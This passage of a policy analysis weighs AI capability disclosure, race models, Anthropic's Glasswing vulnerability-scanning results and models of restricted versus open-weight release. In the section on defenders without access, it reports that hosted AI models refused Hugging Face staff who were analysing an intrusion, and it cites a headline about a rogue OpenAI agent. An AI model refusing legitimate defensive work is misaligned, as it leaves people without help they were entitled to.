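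More competitors make the race more dangerous but can reduce the safety benefit of secrecy. With *e* = 1 and μ = 2, keeping capabilities private instead of public lowers the risk from 42% to 33% for two teams, from 53% to 50% for three, and from 67.2% to 66.7% for five. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) also find that dividing an industry among more firms moves resources from safety to speed. Above a critical number, firms race even though they expect building AGI to leave them worse off.

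A small gap between competitors is not always more dangerous than a large one. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a 2022 working paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, models states that can use a technology before they know how to make it safe. In the model, a very hostile state just behind the leader is willing to use the technology despite the risk, but the shared risk falls if that state catches up. If the states are less hostile, or the state behind is much weaker, that state does not use the risky technology until it has caught up.

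Anyone with access to a released model can measure its capabilities with public benchmarks, so a developer that refused to publish its scores would hide little. But competitors don't know how strong each other's unreleased models are. The balance between public and private information therefore changes with each release.

Developers also choose what to reveal and to whom. The four companies that METR assessed in early 2026 gave it access to their most capable internal models, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). They did not give each other the same access. In both race models, teams cannot choose what to reveal, because the modeller decides what everyone knows. Rivals may also take silence as a sign of weakness if strong developers tend to announce their results, but neither model includes this effect.

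Nobody has measured *m* for the AI race, so its decisiveness is unknown. Developers improve their models partly by using more computing power and data in familiar ways. The results of this extra effort are fairly predictable, which suggests a high *m*, although the results of new methods are less so. The stakes also vary. A company that loses the lead for three months may lose some customers, but it can win them back with its next model. If AI began to automate its own improvement, a three-month lead might decide the race for good. Disclosure is therefore easier to defend for ordinary releases than for the last steps before such a system.

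### Races without a finish line

Because developers release one model after another, they can also respond to what their rivals did last time. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any moment. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, slower than a firm at full speed. When the leading firm's models get ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits.

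Transparency helps here because it lets firms hold each other to an agreement. Each firm can go no faster than safety research as long as the other does the same, and threaten to race if it sees the other speeding up. If capabilities stay hidden until deployment, a firm can break the agreement and build up a lead before anyone notices. For example, if safety research moves half as fast as a firm at full speed and models stay hidden for six months, a firm that cheats gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work.

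Transparency makes a difference only when the risk of disaster is moderate. If the risk is low, the firms do not keep to the safe pace even when models are disclosed quickly. If it is high enough, they can keep to that pace however long models stay hidden. At moderate risk, they can do so only if models are disclosed quickly. Even then, both firms may still race, because neither wants to be the only one to slow down.

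Armstrong and colleagues reach a less favourable view of transparency largely because the teams in their model choose only once. A team that discovers a close rival can cut safety, but it cannot threaten the rival or reward its restraint in a later round. Real developers can make threats and reward restraint, although they may not trust each other to keep promises.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that placing an outside evaluator in each company could reduce the delay, but the evaluator would have to report quickly. METR finished its assessment of the four companies' internal models in mid-March 2026 and did not publish its report until May. An evaluator could in principle support an agreement on pace by confirming that each developer was keeping to it, without publishing exact scores that would show rivals how close they are.

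The safety of a race can also depend on how quickly competitors learn that a rival has stopped. *Racing to Ruin* (2026), by Fudenberg and Koh, models two firms that can stop developing for good, but each learns only after a delay that the other has stopped. If the delay is too long, both may race until disaster strikes, because a firm that stops alone falls behind while the danger continues. A shorter delay usually helps. But when the firms trust each other only moderately, each may prefer to wait for proof that the other has stopped, and a shorter delay makes waiting more attractive. A small improvement in transparency can therefore break an agreement to stop, even though a larger improvement would restore it.

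Sharing methods has a different effect from sharing test scores. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three laboratories going from AI that automates programming to AI that outperforms human experts in every field. In an illustrative scenario, this takes 18 months if they race and 69 months if a common rule binds all three. It would also take 69 months if each laboratory immediately published all its findings about capabilities, because none could then get ahead by working faster.

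That result depends on everyone publishing immediately. If only one company published its methods, it would help its competitors without learning anything from them, which was McCandlish's worry about giving others a roadmap. Gan acknowledges that real publications come late and leave things out, and that foreign rivals can read them too.

Sharing safety information alone does not slow the race in Gan's model. On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord that provides for safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed. The audits could make each company more careful, but each would still gain as much as before from going faster.

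### Do people race harder when they can see a rival?

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) gives some evidence about actual behaviour. The online experiment paired participants as companies in a race, and the final analysis included 338 people. In each round, a safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe choice one and a half. Unsafe choices also brought higher immediate earnings, but increased the chance that a player who won or tied would lose everything. Players could see each other's previous choice, progress, earnings and risk.

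Participants were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had done so. When the two were level and the participant had just played safe, an unsafe move by the opponent nearly doubled the odds of an unsafe reply. Participants who were behind also tended to take more risks than those who were ahead, though this result was less robust. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no significant difference.

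The researchers examined how players responded to each other only after their original hypotheses failed. The experiment suggests that people copy recklessness they can see. But it had no group that played without seeing the opponent, so it doesn't show whether hiding that information would have made players safer. They might have assumed the worst about their opponents.

AI companies have sped up in response to rivals. After Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, Sam Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI and delayed other projects. GPT-5.2 came out in December, less than a month after GPT-5.1, according to Fortune (2025). An OpenAI executive denied that the release was a direct response to Gemini, but The Decoder's *Altman memo* describes an accelerated launch as part of the code red.

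This episode shows that competition affected OpenAI's priorities, but not that the company reduced its safety work. Google had also released a product that could take OpenAI's customers, which puts more pressure on a company than a test score does. If Kokotajlo is right that developers already race about as hard as they can, another announcement would change little.

### What the race models leave out

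In both the Armstrong model and its extension, disclosure changes what teams know but not what they can do. A real announcement can also affect their capabilities, for instance by helping a rival raise money. Both models fix the number of teams, so they cannot show whether an announcement brings new competitors into the race. Neither model includes the possibility that a frightened rival attacks the leader instead of trying to catch up.

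The only disasters in these models come from the developers' own lack of caution. The models leave out theft and criminal misuse, so a developer could score 1 for safety and still publish weights that help someone attack a hospital. The models may therefore support telling competitors how strong a system is, but they don't support letting more people use it. If wider access increased misuse, that harm would have to be added to the probabilities in the tables.

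The models also leave out inequality, except in how much the racers mind losing. A country with no AI industry has no payoff in them, so a race can count as perfectly safe even if the winner keeps all the benefits. They treat enmity, *e*, as fixed, but in practice a leader might reduce it by sharing its gains, which would make losing less frightening, or raise it by using its lead to exclude others. The worked examples suggest that such a change could matter more than disclosure, but they don't show how much sharing it would take.

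## What has giving defenders first access achieved?

The companies that restricted their models in 2026 wanted defenders to repair software before attackers had comparable tools. So far, finding flaws has gone much faster than fixing them. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had listed almost 38,000 suspected flaws in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. It knew of fixes for 629 of them.

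### An older kind of head start

Anyone who finds a flaw in someone else's software faces a smaller version of the choice about disclosing an AI capability. Immediate publication warns users but also shows attackers where to look. Telling only the software's maker gives it time to write a fix, but lets it delay.

Most researchers now compromise through coordinated vulnerability disclosure. They privately tell the maker about the vulnerability and publish the details about 90 days later. If the maker releases a fix sooner, researchers publish about 45 days after the fix, so that users have time to install it. Anthropic follows this convention too, according to its *Project Glasswing* (2026).

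Ashish Arora, Rahul Telang and Hao Xu modelled how long to delay publishing a software flaw for the good of society. A software maker bears only part of the harm its customers suffer, so without a deadline it tends to release fixes too slowly. The threat of publication makes it release them sooner. The best delay is therefore shorter than the maker would choose, but long enough that users don't routinely face attacks before a fix exists.

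An invented example shows how a deadline for publishing a flaw helps. Suppose the flaw costs society $10,000 a week while it is secret and $50,000 a week if it is published without a fix, and the product's maker bears a fifth of either loss. Finishing the fix a week sooner would cost the maker $5,000. While the flaw is secret, that would save the maker only $2,000, so it doesn't hurry, even though society would save $10,000. After publication, each week without a fix would cost the maker $10,000, so it has good reason to finish before the deadline.

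Commey compares this delay to a defender-first window, a period in which selected defenders have a capability before its general release. In both cases, defenders need to finish their work before attackers catch up. A researcher who has found a flaw can extend the deadline if the maker needs more time, but an AI developer can postpone only its own release, so the head start may end when a competitor publishes a similar model.

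### Glasswing's results in May

Project Glasswing's partners used Mythos Preview to examine their own software, while Anthropic used it to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. Anthropic published the most detail about the open-source work. These were its figures on 22 May, six weeks after the launch.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Flaws the model suspected | 23,019 |
| Suspected flaws the model rated high or critical | 6,202 |
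| High or critical suspects that people had checked | 1,752 |
| Real flaws among those checked | 1,587 |
| Flaws the checkers also rated high or critical | 1,094 |
| High or critical flaws reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Reported high or critical flaws with a known fix | 75 |

The last two rows come from a partly different count. Some maintainers had asked to receive reports without waiting for a human check, so the 530 flaws include 175 whose severity only the model had rated.

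About nine in ten of the suspected flaws that people checked were real, but nearly a third of the real ones were less serious than the model had rated them. If the unchecked ones are similar, the 6,202 suspected flaws include nearly 3,900 real ones of high or critical severity. The 75 known fixes would cover about 2% of those.

Some of the repairs were important. Mythos Preview found a way to forge security certificates in wolfSSL, a cryptography library used by billions of devices. An attacker could have used it to run a fake bank website that looked genuine. The library's maintainers have since fixed the flaw.

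The partners' count of more than 10,000 serious flaws is a separate total. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's traffic infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Mozilla's figure is especially useful because it is a count of repairs, and Anthropic did not give a total for the flaws its partners had fixed.

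When Anthropic added about 150 organisations in June, it also planned to shift its help from finding flaws towards fixing them and getting the fixes installed. It reported that many partners were already using the model to write patches and check new code before release.

### What had changed by November

The newest figures cover flaws of every severity, so the baseline for them is the May totals for all severities in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), rather than the 530 and 75 in the table above.

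| Flaws of all severities | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| With a known fix | 97 | 629 |

The share of reported flaws with a known fix doubled, from 6% to 12%, but the number without a known fix tripled, from about 1,500 to almost 4,500. Between the two dates, Anthropic's count of reported flaws grew by about 150 a week and its count of known fixes by about 23. At 23 fixes a week, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the backlog, even if Anthropic reported no more flaws.

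That estimate probably overstates the danger. Some of the reported flaws are minor, and some may not be real, since 3,225 reports went to maintainers without an independent check. Maintainers also fix some flaws without announcing it. But a flaw counts as fixed as soon as maintainers release a fix, even if few users have installed it. Manufacturers that build a library such as wolfSSL into their devices may each have to send out their own update.

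### Why repair became the bottleneck

Before Mythos Preview, finding a serious flaw took rare expertise. The model made finding flaws much easier, but people still had to confirm each one, judge how serious it was and explain it to the maintainers, then design a fix, make sure it broke nothing else and release it. Anthropic hired six outside security firms to check the suspected flaws, but by November people had reviewed only 6,376 of the 37,966.

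A high or critical flaw found by the model took two weeks on average to patch. At that rate, a small project that could work on only one flaw at a time would need 40 weeks to patch 20. Many widely used projects are that small. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) cites research by the Linux Foundation and Harvard, which found that in 94% of the projects examined, fewer than ten developers had written over 90% of the code added in a year. Some maintainers, who were also dealing with a large number of poor AI-written reports from other people, asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

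Companies that repair their own code have patched flaws faster. Customers of Anthropic's Claude Security scanner used it to patch over 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks. They were using Opus 4.7, a publicly available model weaker than Mythos Preview. These flaws may have been easier to fix, but the result suggests that having engineers ready to make repairs can matter more than having the strongest model.

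Much of the money, including Glasswing's $100 million in usage credits, went to computing rather than repair work. The Atlantic Council notes that in March seven companies, including Anthropic, had together given $12.5 million to help open-source maintainers sort incoming reports and fix the flaws. Credits can help a maintainer draft a patch, but they do not pay for the time to review it.

In October Anthropic began offering maintainers a free service called OSS Scanner, which sends them the model's findings without human review. Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) reports that professional testers assessed 97 findings from an early version, all rated high or critical, across 48 projects. They judged 85 worth reporting, 11 real but duplicates, and one invalid. An engineer at OpenSSL, a widely used encryption project, said the reports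 were as good as those from people, and sometimes better.

The results were worse for curl, a program for transferring data. By early November, its maintainers had assessed 25 of 34 published reports, rejecting 19 as not being vulnerabilities and confirming six as low severity. These results don't overturn the test's, because curl is only one project, while the test covered 48 and included only findings rated high or critical. But even a false report takes a maintainer's time, and the new service moves the work of checking reports from Anthropic's paid checkers to the projects.

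### How long would a head start need to be?

A flaw reported on 7 April, the day Glasswing launched, would have reached its 90-day deadline on 6 July. If the maintainers released a fix that day and users took another 45 days to install it, patching would have finished on 20 August. The open-weight model GLM-5.3, which roughly matched Mythos Preview at writing some exploits, came out that month. The four-month head start was therefore just long enough for flaws reported on the first day and fixed at the slowest pace the convention allows.

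The head start was too short for most of the flaws the model found, even though many important fixes will have taken much less than 90 days and an attacker also needs time to find and exploit a flaw. Flaws reported on 22 May would not reach their 90-day deadline until 20 August, and more than two-thirds of the flaws in Anthropic's November total came after that May count.

The benefit of a longer head start would depend on how quickly people could fix flaws. At about 23 fixes a week, three more months would bring about 300 more fixes, leaving thousands of reported flaws unfixed. Doubling the number of people who can check and repair code would produce the same number of fixes in half the time. Installing fixes faster also matters, because attackers can study a published fix to find the flaw it repairs, as the Firefox experiment with GLM-5.3 showed.

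### Can outsiders check the results?

In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) was unconvinced by the May figures. He complained that almost none of the flaws had a patch, that something about the data seemed "fishy", and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it while withholding the details. He also rejected the common belief that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. A reader replied that Schneier could not be sure of this without the missing data.

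Anthropic had given its reasons for both complaints in the same update. It said that publishing details of unfixed flaws would put users at risk, and promised to release more once fixes were widely installed. It said the number of patches was low partly because most reports were still within their 90 days, and partly because its count missed some fixes that maintainers had made quietly. It also admitted that its reports were adding work to an already overloaded system. It conceded that many public models could find large numbers of flaws, but said they were worse than its own model at finding the most sophisticated ones and at exploiting what they found.

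The 90-day deadline no longer explains why so many of the early reports lack a known fix. By November, everything reported by 22 May was more than two months past its deadline. Even if all 629 known fixes were for those 1,596 flaws, about 60% would still lack one. Quiet repairs and false reports may account for some of these, but overloaded maintainers now look like a more important cause.

Anthropic gives outsiders a partial way to check its claims. For each flaw that it has reported or plans to report, it publishes a hash, a short code computed from the written description. Changing even one letter of the description would change the hash, so when Anthropic later publishes the description, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the company did not alter the text. This shows that the finding existed in that form, but not that it was serious. The public ledger of hashes has 7,349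 entries, so more than 30,000 of the suspected flaws have no entry.

*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), from the security company VulnCheck, traces 442 entries in the public catalogue of known flaws to Anthropic, about 0.5% of all entries published in 2026 so far. Attackers had exploited only two of the 442. Patrick Garrity, a VulnCheck researcher who has followed the programme from outside, takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. But attackers never exploit most published flaws, and a successful head start for defenders would also keep the number exploited low.

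Garrity also argues that repairs have stalled, because the ledger listed only 217 flaws as fixed in November, up from 202 in September. The count on Anthropic's dashboard rose faster over the same two months, from 421 to 629. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, had noted the gap between the two counts in September. It is unclear why they differ so much, and Anthropic would be easier to believe if it reconciled them.

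Garrity also argues that other people are finding and fixing the flaws first, because the number of duplicates rose from two to more than 1,600 in two months. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a flaw that matches another of the company's own findings. The rise shows that Anthropic had been counting the same flaws more than once, and it had already reported many of them to maintainers. Anthropic also includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers do not intend to fix in the 94.2% of reviewed findings it says are real, so that figure overstates how many reports were useful.

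However, other defenders have sometimes found the same flaws first. VulnCheck describes a flaw in OpenSSL that the company AISLE found and fixed well before Anthropic reported it. Attackers with similar tools might also find such flaws, so a flaw is not safe to leave unfixed just because the report is private.

### Programmes that supply repairs

OpenAI launched its Daybreak programme in May in response to Glasswing and added a project called Patch the Planet in June. Researchers from the security firm Trail of Bits use OpenAI's models to look for flaws, then check the results and remove duplicates before maintainers see them. They also write and test patches. They worked with 19 projects in the first week, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's new Daybreak initiative will help open-source projects fend off bugs*.

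Exame's *OpenAI acelera busca por falhas, mas correções viram gargalo da defesa* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Patch the Planet had 1,995 findings in 68 projects by 25 October. The researchers had written patches for 679 of them, and maintainers had accepted 466. That is about 26 a week, slightly more than the number of known fixes for Anthropic's open-source reports, although Anthropic had reported flaws to ten times as many projects. The two programmes may count findings differently, and the projects in OpenAI's programme had agreed to take part, but the comparison suggests that maintainers can fix more flaws when experts bring them a tested patch.

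Quick repairs can introduce new faults. Trail of Bits reviewed more than 130 of its own changes that maintainers had accepted and found 21 regressions, meaning things that had stopped working as they had before. Sixteen affected how a program functioned, four affected building or testing it, and one slowed it down. None weakened a security protection. The patches had already passed human review, so the regressions support the maintainers' caution about accepting fixes quickly.

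OpenAI reported much larger numbers for Codex Security, a tool that scans customers' code. By June, people had marked more than 70,000 of its findings as fixed, and the system had automatically judged over 500,000 others fixed. These totals cannot be compared with Glasswing's because they do not show how many findings were serious.

A head start can also help defenders prepare for one especially dangerous flaw. The security firm Calif used GPT-5.6 Sol to find a critical flaw in PHP, a programming language that many websites run on. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes two months of work in which PHP's maintainers wrote the fixes while companies such as Cloudflare prepared protections for their customers. OpenAI disclosed the effort on 21 October. The cloud-security company Wiz had independently found the same flaw and a second one, so the participants could not count on the flaw staying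 secret for long. Some websites still went offline as a precaution.

There appear to be no comparable public results for Google's restricted access scheme or for Gold Eagle, a US clearinghouse for coordinating repairs. Anthropic says it supports Gold Eagle and a similar effort called Akrites, but does not report how many flaws either has helped to fix.

### Defenders without access

A maintainer outside Glasswing could benefit from Anthropic's reports but could not use Mythos Preview to look for related flaws or test a fix. OSS Scanner reaches more projects, but Anthropic intends it for established teams that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. A volunteer project that struggles to keep up may therefore miss out.

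Admitting more defenders would reduce these gaps but make a leak more likely. As an invented example, if each partner had an independent 0.5% chance of letting an attacker in during the head start, the chance of at least one leak would be 22% with 50 partners and 63% with 200. A developer that noticed a leak could close the account, but some security specialists doubted from the start that Anthropic could keep the model from malicious users. Jeff Williams, who founded the software-security group OWASP, called its ability to do so "highly questionable" in Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Project Glasswing to Use AI to Fix Software Bugs With AI*.

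Restrictions can also obstruct a defender who is responding to an attack. After the July break-in at Hugging Face, AI models refused requests from the company's staff. The intruder got in through a malicious dataset, stole credentials and moved through several groups of servers over a weekend. The company's own AI tools helped detect the intrusion, but hosted models, including Anthropic's Fable 5, then failed to analyse it, according to Mint's *OpenAI couldn't stop its own rogue AI. A Chinese model did*.

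The safeguards could not distinguish between studying an attack and planning one. The staff used the open-weight GLM-5.2 to finish an analysis in hours that would usually take days, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Running the model in-house also kept the stolen credentials and other sensitive data inside the company. GLM-5.2 is weaker than Mythos Preview but was good enough for this job, though a company without suitable hardware or staff might not have been able to run it.

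Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's co-founder, concluded that all defenders needed more powerful models without restrictions, "especially open ones". The company's more cautious incident report advised defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines, but said the episode was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. In CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent*, the analyst Shrenik Kothari argued for giving different users different levels of access instead of removing the safeguards.

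OpenAI already had such a scheme but admitted Hugging Face only after the incident (OpenAI, 2026). Admitting it earlier might have prevented the refusals. A developer cannot know which organisation will be attacked next, so it would have to vet many defenders in advance or be able to approve a victim within hours.

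## When is withholding better than release?

Commey's July 2026 model includes the harm that criminals do and the protection that defenders gain, both of which the race models leave out. It compares ways of releasing an AI system by their welfare, which here means the total benefits of using the system minus the harm from misuse. This is the most explicit statement of the trade-off so far, although its numbers are illustrative assumptions.

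### Three groups and four policies

Commey divides the people who might use a powerful AI model into three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, have several ways to get a similar model. Opportunistic misusers would cause harm with a model they could download, but would not go to much trouble to find one. Distributed defenders are the many organisations, from hospitals to volunteer software projects, that protect systems but have no special relationship with the developer.

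The developer chooses one of four policies. It can restrict access to approved users indefinitely, give selected defenders early access for up to two years and then publish the weights with safeguards, publish the weights immediately with safeguards, or publish them immediately with few safeguards. The model doesn't include keeping the capability secret, so it can't be used to judge whether a developer should announce a capability.

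Adversaries and defenders may still find a substitute when access is restricted. Commey gives each group a constant rate, λ, at which this happens. A rate of 0.70 a year means an average wait of 1/0.70 years, or about 17 months. Because the rate is constant, a group that has already waited a year without finding a substitute should expect to wait as long again as it did at the start. The chance that a group still has no substitute at time *t* is exp(−λ*t*). Opportunistic misusers have almost no other route, so their rate is close to zero.

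### Who does a restriction delay?

Let *q* be the amount that the AI model adds to a group's capability. If the developer publishes the weights, the group has *q* immediately. If not, the group has found a substitute by time *t* with probability 1 − exp(−λ*t*), so its expected capability is *q* × [1 − exp(−λ*t*)]. The difference is what release adds:

*q* × exp(−λ*t*).

The table uses Commey's baseline rates and assumes that the model is equally useful to everyone (*q* = 1).

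| Group | Rate per year | Average wait | Chance of a substitute within a year | What release adds at one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 0.95 | 13 months | 61% | 0.39 |
| Distributed defenders | 0.70 | 17 months | 50% | 0.50 |
| Opportunistic misusers | Close to 0 | Very long | Close to 0 | Nearly 1 |

At these rates, restriction holds back defenders more than the adversaries it is meant to stop, as it does whenever adversaries find substitutes faster than defenders do. But release helps opportunistic misusers about twice as much as it helps defenders, so the comparison between defenders and adversaries is not enough to justify release.

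If adversaries found substitutes at a rate of 0.2 a year and defenders at 1.5, release would increase adversaries' access after a year by 0.82 and defenders' by only 0.22. Restriction would therefore delay adversaries more than defenders.

The result also depends on how useful the model is to each side. In Commey's baseline, it is somewhat more useful to adversaries (*q* = 1.10) than to defenders (0.95). With these values, release gives adversaries a gain of 0.43 and defenders 0.47 at one year, but adversaries gain more for the first seven months.

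### When does a defender-first window work?

A window protects people only if defenders deploy protection before adversaries find a substitute and before the window closes. Commey uses μ for the rate at which selected defenders deploy protection, which is different from how quickly they get access. A company may receive the AI model on the first day and need months to test and install a fix.

Deployment and substitution are two events that could each happen at any moment, at rates μ and λ. The chance that at least one has happened by the end of a window of length τ is 1 − exp(−(μ + λ)τ). When one does happen, the chance that it is deployment is μ/(μ + λ). Multiplying these gives the chance that defenders succeed:

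μ/(μ + λ) × [1 − exp(−(μ + λ)τ)].

| Deployment rate μ | Adversaries' rate λ | Window | Chance that defenders deploy first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.95 | 3 months | 42% |
| 2.5 | 0.95 | 1 year | 70% |
| 2.5 | 0.95 | Unlimited | 72% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 1 year | 11% |
| 0.5 | 4 | Unlimited | 11% |
| 1 | 4 | 1 year | 20% |

The first three rows use Commey's baseline, in which deployment takes about five months on average. The fourth is the paper's example of slow deployment and fast substitution. In that example, extending the window from a year to forever makes almost no difference, because adversaries nearly always find a substitute before deployment is complete. Doubling the speed of deployment raises the chance that it finishes first from 11% to 20%. The slow pace of fixes in Glasswing suggests that μ, the deployment rate, may be low for open-source software.

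### When do the other effects of release outweigh the danger?

In a simplified version of the model, harm grows in proportion to what adversaries can do. Commey uses it to find how fast adversaries must find substitutes before release becomes better than restriction. The condition is easiest to read after some rearranging. Let *A* be the yearly harm that sophisticated adversaries would do with the capability. Let *N* be the yearly value of everything else that release changes: the gains from wider use and better defence, minus opportunistic misuse and the cost of being unable to recall the weights. Release is better when

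*N* > *A* × ρ/(ρ + λ).

Here λ is the adversaries' rate and ρ is the discount rate, which makes later harm count for less. Commey sets it at 0.35 a year. The fraction on the right is the share of the discounted future in which restriction would keep the capability from adversaries.

In an invented example, *A* is 100 and *N* is 40. If adversaries found substitutes at the baseline rate of 0.95, restriction would prevent harm worth 27 a year, which is less than *N*, so release would be better. At a rate of 0.2, restriction would prevent harm worth 64 a year and would be the better policy. The two policies are equally good when adversaries would take nearly two years on average to find a substitute.

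If *N* is negative, restriction is better no matter how fast adversaries find substitutes. *N* could be negative for an AI model that helps unskilled people make a pathogen. If adversaries already have an adequate substitute, restriction cannot take it away from them, so release is better whenever *N* is positive.

### The baseline result

In Commey's full model, harm accumulates faster the further adversaries pull ahead of defenders. With the baseline values, the rate is about 0.46 a year (in arbitrary units) when neither side has the capability, 0.49 when both do, 0.12 when only defenders do, and 1.24 when only adversaries do. Under restricted access, only adversaries have the capability for 16% of the discounted future, and that period accounts for 35% of the harm from their contest with defenders.

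The totals in the next table are Commey's. The breakdown applies the paper's formulas to its baseline values.

| | Restricted access | Defender-first window | Open weights with safeguards | Open weights with few safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits of use | 0.23 | 0.75 | 0.97 | 1.14 |
| Harm from sophisticated adversaries, after defence | −1.62 | −1.04 | −1.03 | −0.81 |
| Opportunistic misuse | −0.07 | −0.40 | −0.67 | −1.77 |
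| Irreversible losses from publishing weights | 0 | −0.21 | −0.38 | −0.52 |
| Cost of delay | 0 | −0.17 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **−1.46** | **−1.07** | **−1.11** | **−1.96** |

The defender-first window comes out best by a small margin. It leads to almost the same harm from sophisticated adversaries as immediate release with safeguards. Its advantage comes from postponing opportunistic misuse and irreversible losses, so little of it comes from the defenders' head start. The best window in this calculation lasts 1.72 years, but Commey warns against treating this as a recommendation because it is close to the model's two-year limit.

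The ranking also depends on the assumption that safeguards on published weights deter 62% of opportunistic misuse. If they deterred nobody, restricted access would rank first under the same formulas, at −1.46, ahead of the best window, at about −1.61. Some published models are probably close to that case. GLM-5.2, for example, refused none of the dangerous tasks that SaferAI gave it.

### How much depends on the assumptions?

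Commey repeated the comparison with 2,048 combinations of values for thirteen inputs. Open weights with safeguards did best in 43.6% of them, the defender-first window in 31.3%, restricted access in 18.3% and open weights with few safeguards in 6.8%.

These shares count points in a range that Commey chose, and nobody knows which points resemble the real world, so they are not probabilities. Restricted access did best in only 7.7% of cases when Commey narrowed the ranges, but in 32.3% when Commey widened them, almost level with safeguarded open weights at 33.4%. Many results were also close, especially for the window, which led by less than 0.01 in 118 of the 642 cases where it did best.

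It is more useful to see what moves the shares. The next table compares the lowest and highest quarters of each input's range.

| Input | Cases where restricted access is best, lowest quarter | Highest quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunistic misuse | 2.5% | 38.2% |
| Extra benefits of wider use | 31.5% | 6.5% |
| Adversaries' speed in finding substitutes | 25.3% | 12.9% |
| Hidden costs of the restricted system | 25.8% | 12.7% |

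In this model, whether withholding is better than release depends most on opportunistic misuse, which is how many unskilled people would cause serious harm with a published AI system. The gain to everyone else also matters more than how soon China or a criminal group will have something similar. That timing has a fairly small effect, though much of the public argument over restriction is about it.

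### A more favourable model of the head start

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) supports a defender-first window more confidently. It models a week-by-week race over software flaws. The attacker has to find a flaw and write an exploit. The defender has to find the flaw, write, test and release a fix, and then wait about nine weeks for all users to install it.

They estimate how often each step succeeds in a given week with different AI models. The table shows average times for one flaw, calculated from their estimates for Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. It leaves out the attacker's option of working backwards from a published fix.

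| Who has Mythos Preview | Attacker has an exploit | Defender releases a fix |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (both use Opus 4.6) | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Both | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Only the defender | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

Giving both sides the newer model saves the attacker 4.6 weeks and the defender only 3.0, because the attacker has fewer steps to complete. Giving it to the defender alone puts the fix ahead of the exploit. Landolt and colleagues conclude that defenders benefit from having more capable models than attackers, and gain little when both sides improve together. In a case with two flaws, the best period of defender-only access is 24 weeks. When they randomly varied their estimates for four successive upgrades, some such period was the best policy in 80% to 95% of the draws.

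The success rates come from five copies of GPT-5.1, each playing a different kind of security expert, not from measurements. The paper also assumes that the attacker has only the older model for the whole window. In Commey's terms, λ is zero until the window closes. But GLM-5.3 closed part of the gap with Mythos Preview after about four months, so defenders would have lost part of their advantage before a 24-week window ended. The paper is good evidence that a gap helps defenders, but it doesn't show that a developer can keep the gap open.

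### Where inequality comes in

Inequality affects Commey's total mainly through the benefits of use. At the baseline, restricted access brings benefits of 0.08 a year, against 0.34 for open weights with safeguards. The difference represents what excluded people could have done with the AI model, such as adapting it to a local language or running it without depending on a foreign supplier. The case for release in Commey's model depends heavily on this loss, because restricted access would rank first at the baseline if wider use brought no extra benefits.

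The total does not reflect who receives the benefits, so a gain of 0.1 for a rich bank counts the same as a gain of 0.1 spread over many village clinics. A reader who values equality for its own sake would have to give the clinics' gain more weight.

Commey separately describes a "capability moat", the difference between what privileged and poorly resourced actors can do. Suppose, as an invented example, that a large bank finds substitutes for a restricted model at a rate of 3 a year and a clinic at 0.2. After a year of restriction, the bank has a 95% chance of having found one and the clinic has an 18% chance. Publishing the weights would close that 77-percentage-point gap, provided the clinic could run the model.

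Publishing an AI model could make people more equal but less safe overall. Commey compares this to cheap drones in Ukraine, which at first helped the weaker side defend itself. Once both sides had them, the advantage faded and cheap attacks began to force expensive countermeasures.

### What the model leaves out

Restricted access can bring surveillance of users, unfair refusals, sudden withdrawal and political capture, in which a government or faction gains control over who gets access. Commey names these drawbacks but does not model them separately. They can affect the result only by lowering the benefits of restricted access or raising a single figure for its hidden costs. That figure is zero at the baseline, so the baseline result would be the same even if a government used the list of approved users to reward its supporters.

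Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that when a few cloud companies in a few countries provide the main route to advanced AI, restriction makes everyone else more dependent on them and the technology harder for outsiders to examine, without guaranteeing greater safety. Gomes recommends governed alternatives to both unrestricted release and simple restriction.

Commey's rates also stay fixed whatever the developer does. But a country denied access might pay for its own model, which would raise λ, and a competitor might publish its weights because the leader has not. In *Why Open Source?*, Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel (2026) model the decision to publish as a move in a race in which each developer cares about its distance from its best rival. Publishing brings a developer help from outside programmers but also helps its rivals, so it improves the developer's position only if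 the developer gains more than its best rival does.

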